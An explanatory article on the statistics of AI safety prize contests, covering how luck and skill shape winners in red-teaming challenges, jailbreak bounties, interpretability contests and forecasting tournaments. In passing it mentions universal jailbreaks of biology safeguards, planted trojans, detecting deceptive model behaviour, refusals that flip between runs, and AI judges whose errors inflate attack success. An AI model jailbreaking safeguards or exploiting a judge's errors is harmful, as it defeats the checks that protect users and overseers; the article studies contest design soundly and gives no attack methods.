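# Designing AI safety prize contests so that winners reflect skill rather than luck

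## What these contests reward and where luck enters

In an AI safety prize contest, a company, research group or government body pays outsiders to break AI models, explain how they work inside, or forecast developments in AI. Four kinds are common. In a red-teaming challenge, entrants try to make models violate stated rules, and each success counts as a break. The month-long *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan and the British government's AI Security Institute, ranked entrants by how many pairings of model and forbidden behaviour they broke. A jailbreak bounty pays for one specified finding. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), for example, offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that defeats a model's biology safeguards on a whole set of test questions. An interpretability contest rewards methods of reading a model's internal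 workings. Entrants in the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, for example, submit programs that decide whether a model answered an olympiad mathematics problem by robust reasoning or by relying on a spurious pattern. In a forecasting tournament, entrants assign probabilities to future events. They competed for a share of $30,000 in the *Bridgewater Contest*, which the forecasting platform Metaculus ran with the investment firm Bridgewater from January to March 2026.

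Organisers want different things from the results. Bridgewater wanted to recruit. Metaculus advertised that the previous contest had led to multiple offers for top forecasters, and Bridgewater offered jobs and internships, subject to interviews. Gray Swan also promised its ten most prolific breakers fast-tracked job interviews. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, built a competition into a funding programme for interpretability researchers, in which "blue teams" try to detect deceptive behaviour that nobody has described to them beforehand. Other organisers want to know which method works. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the four successful entries in a 2024 contest to rediscover trojans (hidden flaws planted in a network). One of the four set a new record. OpenAI wants to find flaws so that it can strengthen its safeguards.

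### Skill, luck and selection accuracy

An item is one scored unit of a contest, such as a forecasting question, a model-and-behaviour pair to break, or a test case. Skill is the average score an entrant (a person, team or program) would get over very many fresh items and repeated runs of the same kind. Luck is the part of the entrant's score that would not recur on fresh items, runs or judges. This is the psychometric split of an observed score into a true score plus error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tests of how well people work with an AI assistant. Luck in this sense can include points that don't feel random. If the organisers wrote half the questions on one subject, an entrant who happens to know that subject has earned those points honestly but won't score as high next time.

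Reliability is the share of the variation in entrants' scores that comes from differences in skill. A reliability of 1 means that luck plays no part in the scores, and 0 means that the ranking is entirely luck. The same contest can have different reliabilities depending on what is being ranked. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed leaderboards for AI agents, which combine a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and tracks its progress. The leaderboards had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994 as rankings of complete systems, but only 0.148 to 0.841 as rankings of the underlying models. The same problem arises in contests between people. A team that wins with its own tooling may well be the best combination of team and tooling in the field, but the contest may have measured its members' individual skill badly or not at all,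 which matters to an employer who hires one of them because of the win.

Selection accuracy is how well a contest picks skilled entrants, and there are two natural ways to measure it: the chance that the best entrant wins, and the winner's expected skill. They can disagree. Suppose luck shifts every score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 14 points, and consider a contest between two entrants with skills of 60 and 40. The better one wins about 84% of the time, and the winner's skill averages 57. Now replace the weaker entrant with someone whose skill is 58. The better one wins only 54% of the time, yet the winner's skill averages 59. (The contest deserves little credit for that 59, since drawing lots between the two would also give 59.)

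Statisticians call these quantities the probability of correct selection and the expected opportunity cost, which is the average shortfall of the chosen option from the true best (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026, *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*). In the example, the shortfall is about 3 points with the weak rival and about 1 point with the strong one. Economists have tended to start from the chance that the best entrant wins. In *Three Prominent Tournament Formats*, Ryvkin and Ortmann (2006) assumed that the organiser gains only if the best player wins. They conceded that this is "a serious restriction", because the second-best player is usually worth something too, but defended it for cases where one player is far ahead of the rest or where only first place matters, as in an innovation race. In *The Predictive Power of Three Prominent Tournament Formats* (2008), they added the winner's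 expected ability and expected rank, and warned that any of these measures may both rise and fall as the number of players or the noise increases.

For most AI safety purposes, the winner's expected skill seems to be the better guide. A laboratory that wants ten good red-teamers loses very little if it gets the eleventh-best instead of one of the top ten.

### Scoring a forecast

Judges can simply count breaks or correct classifications, but forecasts are harder to score because a forecast of 80% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. The two most common scoring rules are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero on a yes-or-no question,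 and higher is better.

A forecaster privately believes there is an 80% chance that a company will release a certain model by the end of June. The table shows what she gets for each of four possible answers, and what she should expect given her belief.

| Stated probability | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Expected Brier | Log if yes | Log if no | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.170 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.526 |
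| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.170 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.545 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.196 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.929 |

Under both rules she does best on average by saying 80%. A rule with this property is called proper. An improper rule is easy to write. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability placed on the actual outcome. Under that rule, someone forecasting whether a fair die will show a six would average 0.72 by stating the true 17%, and 0.80 by stating 5%.

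Under both standard scoring rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating her true belief. Let *p* be that belief and *q* the probability she states. Her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². She can't change *p*(1 − *p*), and the other term is smallest, at zero, when *q* = *p*. Her expected log score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope in *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is positive below *q* = *p*, zero there and negative above, so the expected score is highest when *q* = *p*. These proofs cover only the expected score, not the chance of finishing first.

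The rules differ in how they treat confident mistakes. A Brier score on a yes-or-no question can't get worse than 1, while the log score has no such limit. Under the log score, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. The two rules can also rank the same forecasts differently when there are more than two outcomes. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) imagines a football match that Brazil wins. A forecaster who gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss gets a slightly better Brier score than one who gave 55%, 45% and 0%, even though the second gave the win a higher probability. The log score reverses the order because it counts only the probability given to the actual result.

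### Where the luck comes from

Luck in which events come true affects only forecasting tournaments, where it is probably the largest source of luck. MacKay splits a Brier score into an uncertainty that nobody can remove, an "exposure" to how the event turns out (luck), and a "penalty" for being wrong about the probability (lack of skill). If the true chance is 50% and a forecaster says 60%, the penalty is 0.01, while the outcome moves the score by 0.1 one way or the other. This forecaster has a 16% chance of beating somebody who knows every true probability over 100 such questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his department's tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002. He thinks it would take a margin of about 0.02 to show real superiority, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulates tournaments in which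 the most accurate forecasters never win.

Every contest's results depend partly on which items are drawn. Peh and colleagues recount that performance tests in education have long shown that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get. Interpretability contests probably suffer most, because suitable models and planted flaws take a lot of work to prepare. Organisers tend to have few of them, so a method may do well because it suits the particular networks used. Adding more problems on the same networks won't necessarily help. Hardy and colleagues calculated that when a shortage of scaffolds was the main source of uncertainty, even infinitely many extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Some forecasting tournaments also have few items. The Astral Codex Ten post *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* reports more than 4,500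 forecasters on 33 questions, whereas Metaculus gives forecasting bots 300 to 500 questions a season.

The typical problem in red-teaming challenges is that a model may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful requests on four fairly small open models under 20 settings each, changing only the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests were refused in some runs and met with partial or full compliance in others. The study used plain requests, not attacks, and many of the unstable ones concerned copyright, so the rate in a contest could be quite different. If an attack succeeds on one reply in five, an entrant who tries it once will usually conclude that it doesn't work, while one who sends it ten times has an 89% chance of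 at least one success. Free retries remove much of this luck but reward persistence, which may or may not be what the organiser hoped to measure.

Disagreement among judges matters most when a panel picks winners from written reports. A red-teaming contest on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss worked this way, and ndurner, an entrant, reports more than 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. The closest measurement of how a second panel's choices would differ comes from NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference that sent 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again.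 Conference reviewing differs from prize judging, but in both cases experts read long technical documents and choose a minority of them, and a contest with a handful of prizes is far more selective than a conference.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human-verified labels, reports that AI judges of red-teaming output often do little better than chance, and that the judges' errors inflate the success rates of many attacks. An entrant who learns what one AI judge wrongly accepts will keep scoring with that judge but not with another. That success counts as luck under the definition above, however much work went into it.

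Timing matters most in bounties. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all five of its test questions, and it admitted applicants on a rolling basis from April 2026. Two equally skilled testers could find equally good jailbreaks a day apart and receive very different sums, and a tester admitted in a later cohort would have started at a disadvantage unrelated to skill.

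### Buying findings and picking people

How much luck matters depends on what the organiser is paying for. A company that wants to repair its safeguards is buying output, and a flaw is worth the same to it whether the best tester in the field found it or a mediocre one did on a good day. Forecasting tournaments also produce useful output. Metaculus computes a time-weighted median of everybody's forecasts, which does better than most of the individual forecasters and is equally useful whichever entrant comes first.

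A buyer of findings can still be unlucky and pay for nothing if a break exists only because the judge made a mistake. The buyer can usually check whether the break is real by running the prompt again and having another person read the reply.

Someone who hires a contest winner cares about future performance, and the luck in the winning score won't carry over. In a contest with a reliability of 0.5, an entrant who scored 20 points above the average can be expected to score only about 10 points above it on new items. To detect this drop, the employer would need new items and preferably new judges, which amounts to holding another contest. Rerunning the winning entry won't reveal it. The same problem affects grants and the choice of methods, since a funder who backs the interpretability method at the top of a leaderboard needs it to work on models that were not in the contest.

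Many contests try to use one set of scores both to pay for findings and to identify skilled people. Gray Swan divided part of its prize money among all valid breaks and used the total number of breaks to choose ten people for interviews. It broke ties by speed, which doesn't matter to a buyer of findings but could easily decide who gets the tenth interview.

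## Calculations: how the number of entrants and items changes who wins

In the simplest useful model of a contest, an entrant's score *X* is the sum of skill *S* and luck *E*, where luck averages zero and is unrelated to skill. The variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is then Var(*S*) + Var(*E*), so reliability is Var(*S*) / (Var(*S*) + Var(*E*)).

Most contests average or total the results of many items. If the luck on one item is independent of the luck on the others, averaging over *k* items leaves the variance of skill alone and divides the variance of luck by *k*. Let *r* be the reliability of a single item, and choose units in which a single item's total variance is 1. The skill part is then *r* and the luck part is 1 − *r*, so the reliability of the whole contest is *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which rearranges to

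*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910.

A single item is usually a poor measure of skill. Suppose entrants succeed on half the items on average, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The variance of skill is about 0.005, while the variance of one pass-or-fail result is 0.25, so the reliability of one item is only 0.02. Fifty items give a reliability of 0.51, and 200 give 0.80. Reaching 0.90 takes about 440 items, and reaching 0.95 takes more than 900.

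An organiser can estimate reliability after the contest by randomly splitting the items into two halves and correlating entrants' scores on them. The formula with *k* = 2 converts that correlation into the reliability of the full set. For example, a correlation of 0.34 implies a reliability of 0.51.

The formula assumes that the extra items are as good as the old ones and that their luck is independent. Fifty more forecasting questions that all depend on the same product launch would add much less reliability than it predicts. Reliability also depends on who enters. The course notes *statistical traps* illustrate this with football leagues. If the leagues have already sorted players by ability, a test of speed and coordination will barely predict who scores the goals within a league. Scores in a contest final are less reliable for the same reason. If the finalists' success rates have a standard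 deviation of 3.5 points instead of 7, the reliability of 50 items drops from 0.51 to about 0.20, and the final needs four times as many items to be as reliable as the open round.

### What a winning score predicts

If skill and luck are both normally distributed, the best guess at an entrant's skill is the field's average plus the reliability times the difference between the entrant's score and that average. The best straight line for predicting skill *S* from score *X* has slope Cov(*S*, *X*)/Var(*X*). Since luck is unrelated to skill, the covariance equals Var(*S*), so the slope is Var(*S*)/Var(*X*), which is the reliability.

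The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the most skilled of 100 entrants is about that far above average in skill. (*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways of computing this number for any sample size.) At a reliability of 0.5, scores have twice the variance of skill, so the winning score is about 3.5 skill standard deviations above average. The winner's expected skill is half as far above average, about 1.8 standard deviations. In the 50-item contest above, the most skilled entrant would break about 68% of items in the long run. The winner scores about 75% but would break only about 62 or 63% in the long run.

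Someone 1.8 standard deviations above average is still a good hire, because they are better than about 96% of the field, but it would be a mistake to expect 75% again.

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) provides one of the clearer recent measurements of this effect. It re-analyses tests of whether packaged instructions (which the benchmark calls "skills") help AI agents. Among the cases where agents had done well without the instructions, adding them seemed to lower the success rate by 20.8 percentage points. On held-out trials of the same cases, the drop was only 0.1 points, because many of the cases had qualified through lucky initial trials. Among the cases selected because the instructions had appeared to do harm, the average loss shrank from 55.6 points to 6.9. The 95% interval for this remaining loss excluded zero, so the instructions did some real harm, but only about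 an eighth as much as the original results suggested.

### Why a bigger field can pick a better winner and miss the best one

In the table, reliability is always 0.5 and every entrant's skill comes from the same normal distribution. Skills are in standard deviations above the average.

| Entrants | Skill of the best entrant | Expected skill of the winner | Chance that the best entrant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
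| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 43% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 13% |

As the number of entrants grows, the two measures of selection accuracy move in opposite directions. The winner is more skilled on average, because a larger field contains better people and a high score is still evidence of skill. But the best entrant is less likely to win, because more people are close behind and any of them can finish first with a bit more luck. If skill is normally distributed and reliability is fixed below 1, the best entrant's chance of winning falls towards zero.

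More items can partly make up for fewer entrants, and vice versa. Raising the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 by adding items lifts the expected skill of a 100-entrant contest's winner to 2.24, almost as high as with 1,000 entrants at a reliability of 0.5. Which is easier depends on the contest. Recruiting 900 more forecasters may be easy, whereas planting 150 more flaws for an interpretability contest would take a lot of work.

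All this assumes that the newcomers are as good as the people already there. Suppose instead that one entrant succeeds on 60% of items and every rival on 55%, with independent luck. Over *k* items, the difference between two entrants' success rates has a standard deviation of √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.45)/*k*), which is 7 points at 100 items. The better entrant's 5-point advantage is therefore only about 0.7 standard deviations, which gives a 76% chance of beating one rival. To win against 299 rivals, the better entrant has to beat the luckiest of them. A normal approximation gives these chances of finishing first:

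| Items | Against one rival | Against 299 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 4% |
| 400 | 92% | 21% |
| 800 | 98% | 49% |
| 1,800 | 99.9% | 90% |

At 100 items, luck alone lifts the best score among the 299 rivals to about 69%. The winner is nearly always one of them, and the winner's expected skill is 55.2%, compared with 58.8% when there was only one rival. So here extra entrants make both measures worse. An organiser who advertises widely and attracts mostly weaker entrants may end up with a less skilled winner than a small invited contest would have produced. (A 4% chance is still more than ten times the one in 300 that a lottery would give the best entrant.)

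The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the same narrow gap and independent luck for every entrant. In a real contest, entrants usually face the same items, and an item that is nearly impossible for everyone adds little luck to the comparison between them. One entrant may also be far ahead.

How often one entrant is far ahead depends on the upper tail of the skill distribution, as *Modeling the variability of rankings* (Hall and Miller, 2010) shows. The paper examines how many places, counting down from first place, are exactly right in a noisy ranking. If skill has a light tail, like the normal distribution's, the number of correct places grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of items, so doubling it takes about 16 times as many items. Adding entrants hardly changes the number of correct places, provided the number of items grows at least as fast as some small power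 of the number of entrants. If skill has a heavy tail, in which extreme talent is rare but not vanishingly rare, adding entrants increases the number of correct places because the people at the top are further apart.

One example is a ranking of universities by papers in *Nature*. One year of data was enough to be reasonably sure that Harvard came first, and 15 years were enough to settle the top four, but the lower ranks remained unstable. If red-teaming talent is distributed similarly, a modest contest can identify the best entrant even though it ranks everyone else badly. The model can't show whether talent is distributed this way, so an organiser would have to check whether the same person stays far in front on fresh items.

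### How many items are enough

In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) asked how many items a contest needs. In their model, *n* forecasters give probabilities for independent yes-or-no events. A forecaster's accuracy is 1 minus the average squared distance between their forecasts and the true probabilities. The organiser accepts any winner whose accuracy is within ε of the best forecaster's.

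They proved that, for small ε, there are cases in which any method of choosing a winner needs at least a constant times log(*n*)/ε² events to fail no more than one time in eight. This is because fewer events provide too little information, even if the organiser knows every forecaster's honest beliefs. The limit is therefore not caused by strategic forecasting, which is a separate problem and a serious one when only first place pays.

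The luck in an average of *m* events shrinks like 1/√*m*. To detect a difference of size ε, the organiser needs that luck to be smaller than ε, so the number of events needed grows like 1/ε². Frongillo and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters, Alice, who always says 100%, and Bob, who always says 0%. Every event has the same true probability, either slightly above or slightly below one half, so picking the better forecaster is the same problem as finding out which way a coin is biased. Halving the bias quadruples the number of tosses needed.

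The number of events needed grows with the logarithm of the number of entrants. For one inferior forecaster, the probability of a misleadingly good score falls exponentially as events accumulate. With *n* such forecasters, the probability that at least one of them gets such a score is at most *n* times as large. The organiser can therefore offset each tenfold increase in entrants by adding a fixed number of events.

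The simplest method, giving first place to the highest total score, needs at most 2 ln(*n*/δ)/ε² events to keep the chance of a bad choice below δ, if everyone forecasts honestly. This has the same form as the lower bound, so no other way of combining the scores could reduce the number of events by more than a constant factor in the hardest cases. With δ at 5% and ε at 0.1, the formula gives about 1,500 events for 100 forecasters and 2,000 for 1,000. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number for 100 forecasters to about 6,100. A contest organiser should therefore worry much more about how fine a distinction the prize requires than about the number of entrants.

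The pass-or-fail example follows the same pattern. The entrant with a 60% success rate needs about 1,800 items for a 90% chance of beating 299 rivals with 55% success rates, and about 2,300 items for the same chance against 2,999 such rivals. Having ten times as many entrants therefore requires about 30% more items.

For many forecasting tournaments, these event counts are too high. Alice and Bob disagree as much as two people can, so every outcome moves their scores far apart. Real forecasters often give similar probabilities, so most of the luck affects their scores equally and cancels. MacKay showed that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by *d*, the luck in the difference between their average Brier scores over *N* questions has a standard deviation below *d*/√*N*. For *d* = 0.1 and 100 questions, that limit is 0.01, which is the basis for his rule that a gap of 0.02,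 or two standard deviations, begins to look like skill.

The cancellation changes how the required number of questions grows. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probabilities and another is off by *d* on each question. The expected gap in their Brier scores, ε, is *d*², and it equals two standard deviations of luck when the number of questions *N* is about 4/*d*², or 4/ε. The required number therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε rather than 1/ε². A few hundred questions can be enough to distinguish a superb forecaster from a decent one if only those two compete, but a tournament also has to allow for its other entrants.

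### When a higher score is weaker evidence

The calculations so far assume that luck is normally distributed and equally variable for every entrant, so a higher score always means higher expected skill. If that assumption is wrong, a higher score may not mean higher expected skill.

Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that an extreme result is good evidence of skill if skill alone could have produced it. If even a very skilled person would have needed enormous luck, the result mostly shows that the person was very lucky, and a merely good score may be more impressive. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains their two models, one with random noise and one in which each success makes the next more likely. In the second model, the people with the most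 successes were less skilled on average than people with somewhat fewer, because moderately skilled people are far more common than brilliant ones and enough of them got an early lucky break and built on it. An AI safety contest could have the same problem if a high early place on a public leaderboard brings an entrant better teammates or more computing power.

The same post describes earnings data on 49,000 Swedish men that resemble the model's results. Scores on a cognitive test rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly among the highest earners. These data are only suggestive for contests, because wages depend on family and occupation as well as luck, and a cognitive test leaves out most of what makes somebody good at a job.

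*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) uses a model in which half the competitors have skill 1, half have skill 0, and the score is skill plus luck. If luck is normally distributed with variance 1, someone who scores 3 has a 92% probability of being skilled, and someone who scores 10 is practically certain to be. If luck instead follows Student's *t*-distribution with one degree of freedom, which occasionally produces extremely large values, the probability of skill peaks at 72% for a score of about 1.6, then falls to 67% at 3 and 55% at 10. A skilled competitor needs 9 points of luck to score 10 and an unskilled one needs 10, and under this distribution those two amounts of luck are almost equally likely.

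In the simulation, 50 firms competed, and each period new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck was long-tailed and each firm kept its initial luck, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards one half. When luck was redrawn every period, the share kept rising, even with long-tailed luck. In a contest, therefore, repeatedly cutting the field on the same accumulated scores is a poor substitute for testing the survivors on fresh items.

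Most break counts and Brier scores should avoid this problem, because luck is roughly normally distributed in a score that averages many items worth at most one point each. The risk is greater where one item can dominate the total, as when a single discovery counts against dozens of targets at once.

A more common reason for raw averages to rank the wrong entrant first is that entrants attempt different numbers of items. If each item has a reliability of 0.02 and the average success rate is 50%, an entrant who succeeds on 70% of 10 items has an expected skill of only 53.4%, while one who succeeds on 57% of 200 items has an expected skill of 55.6%. If the organiser doesn't know how noisy each score is, a higher score can even imply lower expected skill. The essay *how much do you believe your results* gives an example with medical trials in which quality has a standard deviation of 1, and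 the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half. A reader who can't tell the two kinds apart should expect a quality of 0.64 from a treatment that measures 2.5, but only 0.53 from one that measures 4, because a result of 4 probably came from a noisy trial.

Contest organisers know how many items each entrant attempted. They can require everyone to answer the same items, or shrink each entrant's average according to its reliability before ranking. Luck can still decide the winner when everyone answers the same questions, because it affects the scores of bolder forecasts more. In Aldous's simulated tournaments, where everyone does answer the same questions, the winner is unlikely to be one of the most accurate forecasters.

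### Reporting ranks and winning scores with their uncertainty

An organiser can publish the range of ranks that the data allow for each entrant. Mogstad and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this and applied it to neighbourhoods ranked by social mobility and countries ranked by school results. It puts a confidence interval around the difference between each relevant pair of scores, and makes the intervals wide enough that, with say 95% probability, they all contain the true differences. One entrant counts as outranking another only if the whole interval for their difference is above zero. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) uses the same rule to rank societies. An entrant's best possible rank is one more than the number of entrants who outrank them by this rule. Their worst possible rank is the size of the field minus the number they outrank.

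*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides software for three kinds of confidence sets for ranks. A marginal set covers the rank of one chosen entrant, and simultaneous sets cover everyone's ranks together. The third kind, which is the most useful to an employer, lists every entrant who could be among the true top ten, or however many the employer wants to interview.

In the contest with 300 entrants and 100 items each, the winner scores about 69%. After a standard correction for 299 comparisons, the winner can be confidently ranked above only the handful of entrants who scored below about 44%. The 95% set for the winner's rank runs from 1st to worse than 290th. Such a wide range is appropriate here, because the winner is almost certainly no better than nearly everyone else. Leaderboards for language models have better data but the same difficulty. In one that *SOTA or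 Luck?* (2026) analyses, the 80% intervals for the two leaders' ranks both ran from 1st to 6th, and 13 models had overlapping intervals. The paper recommends grouping models into tiers. This would suit prize contests too, since entrants who can't be told apart could share the money.

The organiser is looking at the winning score only because it came out highest, so an ordinary confidence interval for it is too optimistic. Andrews and colleagues (2024) proposed an interval that corrects for this selection. It contains the levels of true skill that would make the winning score unsurprising among scores high enough to beat the runner-up. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the method and its main weakness.

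Suppose luck adds a normally distributed error to each score, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the winner scores 69%. If the runner-up scores 60%, selecting the top scorer hardly inflates the winning score, and the corrected estimate is 68.8%. If the runner-up scores 67%, the corrected estimate drops to 61.7%. The corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but in the closer contest its 95% interval runs from 22% to 78%, which is too wide to be useful. Close finishes always produce wide intervals, because a score that only just beat the runner-up's gives little information about how good the winner is.

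Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid, which limits the conditional interval using a cruder one that is wide enough to cover every entrant at once. In the example with 300 entrants, the cruder interval on its own would be about 50% to 88%. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid's guarantee is weaker, because it is right 95% of the time over all contests but not necessarily among contests that a particular entrant wins. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter intervals than existing methods by adding a little randomness to the selection, and they suggest using this for the top models on leaderboards. It would be harder to use for a cash prize, because an entrant who had the highest score but lost to the organiser's random numbers would have good reason to complain.

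Shrinking the score towards the average is simpler and often more useful, because it uses every entrant's score. Among 300 entrants with 100 items each and success rates near 55%, luck alone produces scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the actual scores are no more spread out than that, the estimated reliability is about zero and the best estimate of the winner's true success rate is about 55%, whatever the runner-up scored. But this method treats the winner as a typical member of the field, so it underestimates anyone who is far more skilled than the rest. The organiser would need to test the winner on more items to find out whether this had happened.

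## Simulations: why the best forecaster often loses a tournament

In a large forecasting tournament, someone who knows every true probability may never finish first, even though they would beat almost any single rival. Aldous showed this by simulation in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*.

His tournament has 100 yes-or-no questions, ten at each true probability of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Every entrant gives one probability per question, and the lowest total Brier score wins. Entrants differ only in how far their forecasts are from the true probabilities. On each question, someone with an error of 0.1 is equally likely to be 10 percentage points too high or too low, independently of the other questions. Forecasts never go below 0% or above 100%.

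With only two entrants, the more accurate one usually wins. An entrant whose error is 5 points smaller than the other's wins about 75% of the time, and one whose error is 10 points smaller wins about 90% of the time. An entrant with no error beats one with an error of 0.1 in 87% of tournaments.

Aldous then entered 300 forecasters at once, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate entrants never won. He remarks that one might well suspect a mistake in the code, but a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology found the same pattern. Den Rooijen (2026), in *Competing in a Prediction Tournament*, ran the same set-up 100,000 times and counted the wins of selected entrants:

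| Entrant's error | Place in order of accuracy | Wins in 100,000 tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1st | 0 |
| 0.05 | 51st | 318 |
| 0.1 | 101st | 896 |
| 0.15 | 151st | 524 |
| 0.2 | 201st | 205 |
| 0.25 | 251st | 65 |
| 0.299 | 300th | 24 |

If the winner were chosen by lottery, each entrant would win about 333 times. The 51st most accurate entrant, who is only 5 points off on each question, therefore wins no more often than they would by lottery.

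The tournament still selects for skill to some extent, even though the best entrant has zero chance of winning. On 100 fresh questions, the winner can expect to score about 1.3 points better than a randomly chosen entrant, based on interpolation between the figures in the table. The perfect forecaster would score about 3 points better than a random entrant.

### How a lucky entrant beats a perfect one

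Aldous explains the result with a simpler case that he works out by hand. Suppose all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and loses 0.25 points per question whatever happens, for a total of 25. Another entrant says 40% or 60% at random, losing 0.16 points on a question if the error is in the direction of the outcome and 0.36 otherwise, so the expected total is 26. Aldous gives the standard deviation as 0.98 (the exact value is 1), so the second entrant beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. To win, the second entrant needs at least 56 lucky errors out of 100, because a lucky error saves 0.09 points compared with saying 50%, while an unlucky one adds 0.11 to the loss.

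A single rival has only a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, but the entrants' scores are independent in this case, so the chance that at least one does rises quickly with the number of rivals. With five such rivals, at least one will more likely than not beat the perfect forecaster. With 100, the chance that none does is about one in two million, and the best of them will typically score around 23.5.

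Adding more perfect forecasters to the contest wouldn't improve the chance that one of them wins, because they would all give the same forecasts and get the same score. The less accurate entrants make different errors, and with enough of them, somebody's errors will happen to match what occurred. Aldous compares this to a shooting contest in which everybody aims at red targets but is scored on the distance to invisible blue ones, each a random distance from its red target. The best shooters all hit the red targets and score about the same, while some of the worse shooters happen to hit nearer the blue ones.

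The same arithmetic explains why the winner tends to come from around 100th place. When every true probability is 50%, an entrant with an error of *σ* expects a score of 25 + 100*σ*², and luck has a standard deviation of 10*σ*. If the entrant's luck is *z* standard deviations better than average, the score is

25 + 100*σ*² − 10*zσ*,

which is lowest when *σ* = *z*/20. In a field of 300, the luckiest entrants are two to three standard deviations better than average, so the error most likely to produce a winning score is between 0.10 and 0.15. With a smaller error, even extraordinary luck doesn't improve the score much. With a larger one, the entrant loses more through inaccuracy than luck is likely to give back. In the main simulation, many of the true probabilities are closer to 0% or 100%, where luck makes less difference to the comparison, and a similar calculation gives a range of about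 0.08 to 0.12.

Over *N* questions, the error in the all-50% case becomes *z*/(2√*N*), so an organiser must ask four times as many questions to halve it. Even with 400 questions, the typical winner would be 5 to 7 points off.

Aldous found a similar effect when he looked at the accuracy of everyone in the top ten, not just the winner. In the all-50% case with 300 entrants, about 40 can be expected to beat the perfect forecaster, who would therefore almost never make the top ten. An organiser who interviewed the top ten would meet people who are better than average, but would almost always miss the best forecaster.

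### When even the best entrants make sizeable errors

The result depends heavily on some forecasters being nearly perfect. Aldous repeated the simulation with errors from 0.05 to 0.35, then 0.1 to 0.4, and finally 0.15 to 0.45. As he raised the range, more accurate entrants soon had a better chance of winning, as expected. But the winners were still less concentrated among the very best forecasters than one might have guessed.

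This fits the calculation above. If the smallest error in the field is 0.15, everybody's scores vary enough for luck to produce a winning score, and a less accurate rival gains nothing from a larger error. Aldous concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only when the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. A tournament could therefore be better at finding its best entrant if it used questions that nobody can forecast well than if it used questions that a few people can forecast almost perfectly.

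The organiser can't easily tell which kind of tournament they are running. The expected difference between two entrants' scores depends only on the difference between their squared errors, so with enough questions, scores show who is more accurate, but not how accurate anyone is. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, call estimating someone's absolute error "a deep question". The organiser can estimate it roughly for the best-scoring entrants from the spread of scores, but only under a model whose assumptions are hard to verify.

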